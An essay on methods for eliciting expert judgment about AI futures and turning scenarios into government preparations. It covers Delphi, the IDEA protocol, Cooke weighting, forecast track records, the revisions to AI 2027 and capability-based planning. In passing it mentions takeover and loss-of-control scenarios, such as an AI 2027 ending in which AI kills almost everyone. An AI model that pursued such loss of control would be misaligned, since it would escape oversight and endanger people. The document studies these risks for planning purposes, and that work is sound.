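Organisers must first decide what counts as expertise. Someone who trains AI models may know little about bank supervision or how ministers make decisions, and a scenario about a sudden jump involves all three. The Centre for Future Generations therefore recruited specialists in forecasting, Chinese AI policy, American national security and biological risk, and gave some of them questions specific to their fields. It admits that some important experts had no time to take part. Panel work tends to fall to people who are paid to think about such scenarios.

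The Ottawa workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Officials can then speak more freely without fear of being named in the press. But junior staff may still hesitate to contradict a senior official, because everyone in the room knows who is speaking. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), keeping panellists anonymous to one another stops the most senior participant from setting the answer in the first round.

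A facilitator runs the discussion, makes sure that people are answering the same question, asks for reasons as well as conclusions, and draws out those who have said little. Facilitators should keep their own views to themselves, but they still have influence because they usually write the summary that goes back to the panel. An outside facilitator helps if the organisers already have a view. In Ottawa, staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, led two of the small groups.

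Organisers often handle dissent with a disclaimer. Both the Ottawa report and the 2026 British scenarios include a note that their contents may not reflect the views of everyone who contributed. Readers learn that some contributors may disagree, but not what they disagree about. A panel can do better by publishing the vote count, the scenarios that narrowly missed selection, and a short statement from anyone who thinks the group has made a serious mistake.

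### Delphi

Scenario teams may refuse to estimate the probability of a whole scenario, but planners still need numerical estimates for parts of it, such as how soon an AI capability might arrive or how much it would help an attacker. Three common methods exist for getting these estimates from experts.

RAND developed Delphi, the oldest method, in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The organisers repeat this until the panel agrees or the answers stop changing. In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. Later answers were much closer together, but their accuracy was never tested.

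*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, run in late 2025, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations went on as they were. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Losses on that scale are much easier to imagine than a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues note that experts may have had different harms in mind. They also say that the figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

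Agreement among panel members can be misleading. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) criticises Delphi and similar methods for defining consensus inconsistently and for losing the conditions that experts attach to their answers. Dropouts can also create a false consensus. If 14 of 20 experts agree, agreement is 70%. If four of the six dissenters then leave, it rises to 88% without anyone changing their mind. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* therefore advises organisers to fix the stopping rule in advance and to report how many people left between rounds.

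The evidence on Delphi's accuracy is favourable but old. In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. Many of these studies asked students general-knowledge questions, which is very different from asking specialists about future AI.

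### The IDEA protocol

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) works for AI. Each expert studies the background material, makes a private first estimate and writes down the reasons. The organisers collect the answers and lead a discussion of the main disagreements. The discussion is mainly meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, and nobody has to agree or change their answer. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the results, often by taking the median.

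To reduce overconfidence, experts using IDEA also give each estimate in four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Analysts can then rescale each range to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is that an ability will arrive in 20 months, with a range of 10 to 40 months and 50% confidence. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/50, which gives 4 to 52 months.

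Asking experts to estimate risk at several levels of AI performance takes a lot of work. For one model of ransomware attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert, covering ten risk factors at five performance levels. These give planners an estimate of how much the danger rises when an AI model reaches a given benchmark result, which is the kind of link they need to set a trigger.

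In a 2018 test, Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people in eight groups to estimate 14 future events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, then compared the estimates with what happened. Group estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and second-round estimates were better than those from the first round. But the reef has long records and established measurement methods, so the experts had more evidence than they would when estimating the effects of an AI system that does not yet exist.

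### Cooke's performance weighting

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty accurately. Experts first answer about ten test questions from their field, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

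Cooke's method gives these answers two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do as badly by chance. The truth should fall between a well-calibrated expert's outer values nine times in ten. An expert whose ranges contain it only four times in ten scores near zero, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts. The second score, information, is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be right by giving uselessly wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

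Suppose five experts estimate when an AI system will first complete a named task. The table shows invented figures for the chance each expert gives of this happening within a year, with a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | Chance within a year | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 20% | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| D | 30% | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0 |
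| E | 85% | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The median is 20%, the plain average is 30%, and the weighted average is 0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.5 × 85%, or about 50%. A government might wait at 20% and act at 50%, so the choice of method could determine whether it acts. The median would be the same if E had said 99%. This limits the influence of a crank, but also that of the one person who has seen something important. Organisers should therefore publish the individual estimates as well as the combined one.

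In 2017, Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies that had used the method. For each study, they used most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines statistical accuracy with the narrowness of the ranges. The gain came from narrower ranges, as equal weighting was still somewhat more statistically accurate.

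Suitable test questions about AI are hard to find. Organisers could ask about benchmark results due in the next few months, but skill at predicting those may not carry over to predicting an unprecedented jump. All the evidence for the three methods comes from questions whose answers researchers could check. This evidence gives planners a reason to use the methods for the numbers inside a scenario, but it does not show that the methods help a panel choose better scenarios.

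### Votes and awkward extremes

A vote tends to favour futures that many experts find fairly interesting over those that a few consider vital. If each expert chooses five of 13 futures, the average future gets votes from 38% of the panel. If 20% of the experts think a future is essential and the rest think it absurd, it will probably lose. Yet that future may be the one planners most need to consider, because nobody is preparing for it.

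GO-Science dropped awkward cases both before and after its 2023 vote, so examining only the vote would miss much of the problem. The team excluded benign futures beforehand, and it lost the most capable open models when it merged scenarios in 2026. The panel did vote for the most capable AI, as two of the five winning scenarios had the top capability score. Four of the five scenarios in the 2026 set were also developed from those that the hurried panel chose in 2023.

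Organisers can reserve a place for the scenario with the most strongly committed minority of supporters, or choose the set of scenarios whose scores differ most from one another. They can also favour neglected extremes, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota did, but someone still has to decide which extremes are worth the time. A set full of extremes can also mislead readers about the odds. If three of five scenarios involve superintelligence, some readers will take its chance to be about 60%, whatever is written in the introduction.

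### Experts with the same blind spots

The people who write AI scenarios often know one another. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Hamish Hobbs both advised the scenario teams at GO-Science in 2026 and at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels. Ó hÉigeartaigh also took part in Saeri's study. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also reviewed the CFG scenarios, along with members of the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI and RAND. The CFG team was encouraged by GO-Science's use of morphological analysis. Agreement between these exercises is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

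Adding more experts of the same kind helps little. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n experts is equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 20 is equivalent to three independent experts, and a panel of 272 to 3.3. The real correlation among AI experts is unknown, but it is unlikely to be zero because so many of them read the same benchmark charts.

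Recruiting people with different training and sources is more useful, because insurers, hospital managers and professional hackers would worry about different things. Organisers can also ask a separate group to assume that every scenario turned out to be wrong and explain how. Neither method will reveal a blind spot that everyone shares, and outsiders may need weeks of briefing, usually from the same small circle of specialists.

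Some researchers have replaced the experts with AI. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models play all the panellists and the mediator, so organisers can repeat the exercise with one thing changed. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) has a model simulate experts who agree on how the parts of a scenario affect one another, then uses a mathematical check to find consistent combinations. This could save a lot of time. The Brussels scenarios took eight months, long enough for AI time horizons to grow more than threefold at the 131-day doubling time METR found. But simulated experts who all run on one model are likely to share its errors, even when they are given different jobs, and the company that supplies the model has an interest in the answer.

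### Developers' staff

People who work for AI developers often know about a jump first, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview. A panel without such people may spend its time on questions that a developer has already answered. But developers' employees also have jobs, shares and reputations at stake. This could lead them to overstate progress, which attracts investors, or to play down dangers, which attract regulation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise caution about companies' claims that human-level AI is near, but point out that some independent observers find similar dates plausible.

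The simplest way to limit industry influence on a panel is to exclude people who work in the industry. The Centre for Future Generations invited nobody with a direct industry affiliation, although one of its reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. A panel chosen this way may learn of unreleased systems only through former staff, whose knowledge soon goes out of date. GO-Science took the opposite approach in 2026, and its 16 named outside advisers included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Because the advisers are named, readers can at least take their employers into account.

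Saeri and colleagues let people with commercial or policy interests take part, but kept them out of the design and analysis and reported only combined results. In a panel of 272, one self-serving answer hardly moves the average, but a bias shared by many company employees would, and anonymity makes such a bias harder for readers to detect. Organisers could publish separate averages for company staff and everyone else, though in a panel of 30 this might reveal who said what.

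A better arrangement is to separate giving evidence from making judgments. Developers' staff can present unreleased results, answer questions and correct technical mistakes, then leave the room before the rest of the panel chooses scenarios or makes estimates. The panel still gets most of their knowledge without giving them a vote. They can still choose which results to show, so the panel also needs someone from an organisation with independent access to the models, such as AISI or METR.

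## How well have forecasts and scenarios served?

Many forecasts about AI made between 2021 and early 2026 have now reached their target dates. Forecasters generally expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, although they overestimated progress on a few tests. Much less is known about scenarios, because few researchers have tested whether they improve decisions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

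In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, if science continued undisrupted. In the 2022 survey, 738 researchers had put that date at 2060. The date moved 13 years closer in about one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The later survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, so the two groups differed somewhat.

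The wording of a question can change a forecast far more than a year of news does. The 2023 survey also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and the combined answer was 2116. That is 69 years after the date given for machines doing every task better than people, even though such machines should be able to do every job. Researchers asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year also implied later dates than those asked for the year when the chance would reach a given level.

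Each respondent supplied three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then had to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgment (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose half of a panel is sure that a milestone will arrive by 2035, and the other half is sure that it will not arrive before 2100. The average probability is 50% for the 65 years in between, so a tiny change in the answers could move the median date by decades. These surveys are therefore better evidence of how opinion is shifting than of when milestones will arrive.

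One of the survey forecasts has already proved decades too late. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. According to Scientific American, the problem "as written" is solved.

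### Tournaments and benchmark forecasts

Benchmark forecasts are easier to check because they have a number and a deadline. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four tests in June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Multiple-choice exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
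| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had given a full range of probabilities for each test. The results on mathematics and the exams were above nearly everything they had thought plausible. They had not expected AI to pass 50% on the mathematics test until 2025. But they had slightly overestimated progress on altered images.

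The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared subject experts with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The 169 participants made forecasts in 2022, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%.

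*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's current program of frequent surveys of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In 2025, the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the event happened about a year after the forecast. A single early success does not refute a 60% forecast, but other results also suggest that forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress.

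In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The percentages make the miss look larger than it was because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. The forecast for 2026 amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. Earlier models had already solved three between them.

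In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

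The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about 216 days, close to METR's original estimate of 207 days but much slower than its newer estimate of 131 days. The newer estimate would have given a time horizon of about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Todd, who sits on the panel, admits to a similar mistake. In early 2025, Todd often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the faster one because it was unclear whether the speed-up would last.

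The panel has since raised its expectations modestly. Asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In an earlier wave, experts estimated what share of the panel would describe progress up to 2030 as "rapid". The institute presented their average answer, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expected share of the panel is different from a probability. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25%.

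### Who was wrong, and in which direction

Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's comparison is informal, but experts also did better than superforecasters on AI in the tournament.

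Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In a survey about 2025, respondents predicted that AI would score 88% by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, but the best score was 81%. Flawed test problems do not seem to explain the shortfall, because different models had together solved 87% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on national output or employment.

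Many of the recent misses happened because progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, so they are closer to one large surprise than to dozens of independent ones. If progress slowed, the forecasters who have just switched to earlier dates could turn out to be too early. Planners therefore have good reason to start from the recent trend and to use wider ranges than forecasters usually give.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

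The AI Futures Project has published enough dated forecasts to show how its views changed. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a fictional American company that nearly automates coding in early 2027. The company's AI systems then improve themselves until they reach superintelligence about a year later. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down, and people survive.

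Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP), co-author Eli Lifland explained that 2027 was roughly lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date when the group began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but changing the dates would have meant rewriting much of the story. The team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years. The most likely year can come before the median because more than half of the total probability can be spread across later years.

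| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Early 2027 in the scenario; 2030 for Lifland | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 for Kokotajlo; early 2032 for Lifland | New model |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo; mid-2030 for Lifland | New evidence |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | New ways to set the model's inputs |
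| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 for the whole group | METR's report on Anthropic |

In December 2025, the group moved its dates later, mainly because it assumed in its new model that AI would speed up research less before fully automating coding. The group also changed the milestone from the superhuman coder of *AI 2027* to an automated coder, which is slightly easier to reach. That change alone should have made the date earlier.

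The next change came mostly from evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's enlarged test suite and results from three new models, which led Kokotajlo to cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. But after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That was a judgment about what the milestone requires, and at a four-month doubling time it accounts for about six months of the total shift of roughly a year and a half.

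By August, the group doubted that any particular time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other measures: the speed-up that programmers get from AI and the revenue of AI companies. The group also said that its dates assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so a government should not read them as forecasts of what will happen if it intervenes.

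The most dramatic forecast is from November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

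The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The group converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even under the most aggressive version of its model, so large an effect by November had less than a 4% chance. The group kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold figure, and in half of these a superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

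Filtering the model this way is risky because a model that gives an observation less than a 4% chance may be wrong, and the few remaining simulations may combine unusual assumptions. The group acknowledges that it has not worked out why the model failed. The simpler extrapolations partly avoid this problem, but most of them also depend on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the last step of the forecast, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. METR measured how fast AI research was going, which is little evidence of how quickly that step would happen. The step could require data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. So the evidence for the earlier milestone is considerably better than for the later one. In 19 months the forecasting group moved its central dates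 by about a year or more three times, once later and twice earlier, so a plan tied to any one of them would soon have needed rewriting.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Readers can already check many of the predictions for 2025 and some for 2026. Most of the results below come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and the revenue figure for September 2026 comes from Todd.

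| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%. The figure depends on the averaging method. In February, it was 58–66% when each category of prediction had equal weight and 75–84% when each individual prediction did. The group also grades its own work, although it publishes the individual results.

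There is disagreement about what was originally predicted for time horizons. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but 66% as fast as on the graph the group published, which contained an error. AI's contribution to software research was behind schedule, mainly because the group now thinks it overestimated the starting point.

The political predictions have done worse. In *AI 2027*, China brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a national priority, which has not happened. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), has a similar record. Nardo (2026) writes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that its technical predictions held up but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Officials should therefore trust such scenarios least where they describe how governments respond. Nobody can yet grade the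 central predictions of *AI 2027*, including the rapid self-improvement in 2027 and both endings.

### Do scenarios improve decisions?

A scenario can be inaccurate and still help people prepare, so its usefulness must be tested separately from its accuracy. The few controlled studies mostly involve students and business problems. In experiments Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, business students gave wider, less overconfident ranges for uncertain quantities after working with plausible scenarios. In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made management students less influenced by how a problem was framed than conventional planning did. The students also rated their decisions more highly, but that doesn't show the decisions were better.

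Role-play has stronger evidence, at least for predicting how people will act in a conflict. In a 2002 study, Kesten Green used six real conflicts whose outcomes the participants did not know. People who only read a description predicted the correct decision 28% of the time, and game theory experts did so 37% of the time. When groups acted out the parties' roles, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. But these conflicts had known parties and a few clear possible outcomes, and a jump in AI capability may have neither.

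The best-documented role-play about AI is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to develop very powerful AI. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which research to fund. It can keep either choice secret, and a facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

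In the games, government policy was usually slow and reactive, and companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams stole one another's AI models in nearly every game. Cooperation usually needed a government to impose it, and agreements were hard to verify. Blocs losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

These are the facilitators' observations, not a test of the game's effect. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the study. They had filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk, and at least 39 games included people who worked in the field or were training to. Some patterns may also come from the rules, since a limit of two policy actions per turn could make any government look slow. Rapid AI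 progress was built into the game, so its appearance in the results is not evidence that it will happen.

The games are still useful for finding questions that a plan has missed, such as what a government would do if a rival stole a model during a crisis. To test whether the games improve decisions, researchers could randomly assign officials to a game or to a written briefing of the same length, then have independent judges score how each group handled a new problem.

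### Vivid stories and missing probabilities

Critics of scenarios worry that a detailed story feels more likely than it is. Each added detail can make a story easier to imagine, but it also makes the story less probable, because every detail has to be true. If five independent details each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 17%. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. One group gave this an average chance of 0.14%. Another group gave an average chance of 0.47% to both the break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

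Using several scenarios may not solve the problem. Philip Tetlock, now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, had experts work through many possible futures for a country. They raised the probability of each one as they imagined it, until the probabilities added up to well over 100%.

Scenario writers reply that a vague forecast has its own bias. In Lifland's example, a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely story for any single month leaves it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%. A story built only from the likeliest next steps will therefore contain too few dramatic events. This is a good reason to write surprising scenarios, but it doesn't justify judging their likelihood by how convincing they feel. A panel that also wants probabilities should estimate them separately and make them add up to 100%.

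A second complaint is that a government cannot work out what to pay for first from scenarios without probabilities, such as those from Britain's Government Office for Science. If a precaution costs £10 million and would save £100 million in one scenario and nothing in the others, it is worth buying only if that scenario is more than 10% likely.

Defenders can reply that officials need only know whether the chance is above or below 10%. Experts who put it at 20% and 60% would both support the precaution. Precise numbers can also mislead, and a government that had relied on median forecasts of AI since 2021 would have given too little priority to fast progress. But when estimates fall on both sides of 10%, such as 2% and 30%, officials still have to judge the likelihood, and it is better to write that judgment down than to leave it implicit in the budget.

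To judge how much a policy would change the probability of a scenario, officials need a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a major cyberattack if the government restricts a model and the chance if it does not. A single probability for the scenario is not enough, even if it is reliable. AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), but it is still unclear how well they handle conditional ones. Conditional forecasts are also harder to grade, because the government adopts only one of the two policies.

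## How do scenarios become a list of preparations?

A government that has several scenarios but no agreed probabilities for them still has to decide which preparations to pay for. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) at RAND set out robust decision making, a method for policies whose effects last for decades. Planners who use this method start with a plan and search for futures in which the plan fails.

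### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners and analysts work in a loop. The planners agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. The analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures in a computer model, then use statistics to find what the failures have in common. The planners revise the plan to fix those failures, or decide the fix costs too much, and the analysts run the model again.

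*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for a water agency in southern California. In 2005 the agency wrote a long-range plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to deliver. The plan failed if its total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate, which happened in about 120 of the 200 cases. Most failures came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of that rain soaking into underground stores, and unexpectedly large climate effects on imported water.

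RAND then tried the same plan with a review every five years, in which the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap had grown beyond a set size. The number of failures fell to about 30. When the agency also invested early in recycling and in storing water from wet years, the number fell to 25, so nearly all of the improvement came from the regular reviews and corrections.

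The analysts chose the cases to cover a range of assumptions, so these counts are not probabilities. The improvement also comes from a simulation in which the agency always noticed the gap and acted on it.

The method can also show which assumption a disagreement depends on. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the chance of a very large attack, and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured victims. The Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, the guarantee saved money.

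*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), an earlier paper by Mengesha, recommends the same approach for AI. It warns that policies built on contested forecasts lead either to gridlock, because people cannot agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence in plans that fail when events turn out differently. But robust decision making usually needs a model that links actions to results. Engineers know roughly how rainfall affects a water supply, but nobody has a tested model of how much harm a government testing institute would prevent after a capability jump. Officials can still make rough estimates of the costs and see which ones the choice depends on.

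### A worked example of regret

Suppose a government can wait, build the capacity to test AI models, or impose strict limits on developers now. The table gives invented costs, including spending and damage, for each plan in three futures. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is the plan's cost minus the cost of the best plan in the same future.

| Plan | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
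|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 4 (2) | 10 (7) | 7 |
| Build testing capacity | 1 (1) | 2 (0) | 5 (2) | 2 |
| Strict limits now | 5 (5) | 3 (1) | 3 (0) | 5 |

A common rule, minimax regret, is to pick the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that plan is testing capacity, which is never more than 2 points worse than the best choice.

Suppose fast progress arrives before the testing staff are ready, so that capacity costs 9 in that future instead of 5. Capacity's largest regret rises to 6, and strict limits become the better choice, with a largest regret of 5. The two plans tie if capacity costs 8 in that future. Officials who disagree about the choice should therefore ask how soon testers could be in place.

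Minimax regret ignores how likely each future is. Using the figures in the table, an official who gave slow progress an 85% chance, steady progress 10% and fast progress 5% would choose waiting, which has the lowest average, at 0.9 compared with 1.3 for capacity. An official who gave fast progress an 80% chance and the other two 10% each would choose strict limits, at 3.2 compared with 4.3 for capacity. The rule gives both officials the same answer, which is useful if they cannot agree but wasteful if one has good evidence.

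It also assumes that people can put money, deaths and lost inventions on one scale, and that the list of plans is complete. Suppose capacity costs 7 in the fast future and still wins. Adding a crash programme that costs 9, 5 and 1 in the three futures makes strict limits win instead, even though the crash programme itself does badly. The new plan lowers the best achievable cost in the fast future, so capacity looks worse by comparison.

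Other rules for choosing a robust plan can give different answers. A rule that minimises the worst-case cost ranks capacity and strict limits in the table equally, because both cost 5 at worst. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five measures of robustness on a European energy policy, finds that they emphasise different aspects of robustness, and recommends using several.

Planners using the full method would also consider plans beyond the three they started with. One might be to build capacity now and draft limits that the government could impose if progress turned out to be fast. If that plan cost 1.5, 2.5 and 4, its largest regret would be 1.5, lower than for any plan in the table. This improvement depends on a trigger that gives officials enough time to impose the limits.

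### From scenarios to capabilities

A real government has dozens of possible preparations to compare. To do this, Mengesha and colleagues use structured human ratings instead of a computer model. Their method, capability-based planning, ranks what a government must be able to do in a crisis.

The team first collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentrations of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each class they chose three either-or questions. In the cyber class, the questions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have the technology, and whether the AI acts by itself or waits for human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways per class, or 32 in all, although the paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The team chose scenarios for variety rather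 than likelihood, and when several fitted the same combination, they chose the most severe.

A capability in this system is an action on a target, such as containing (the action) an AI system that people are already using (the target). The team listed 65. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
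- Deployable (D): could a competent government use it in time without having prepared for it?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because nothing else could realistically take its place?

If the capability is not applicable, the raters leave the rest blank. Otherwise, they also score its effectiveness (E) and its externalities (X), meaning the burdens of using it, from 1 to 3. An X of 1 means the action takes only money and effort. An X of 3 means it causes severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger. Keeping the scores separate prevents a very effective but very harmful action from looking average.

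A government then picks a decision rule that suits its aims. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability's score is the number of scenarios in which it applies (A), is at least partly effective (E ≥ 2) and does not cause severe harm (X ≤ 2). The other rules change these conditions, and one of them also uses the severity of the scenario (S), where 3 means a threat to human survival.

| Rule | Conditions | What it favours |
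|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2 | Capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe harm |
| Decisive-only | E = 3 ∧ X ≤ 2 | Capabilities that change the course of a crisis |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2 ∧ X = 1 | Capabilities that help and cost only money and effort |
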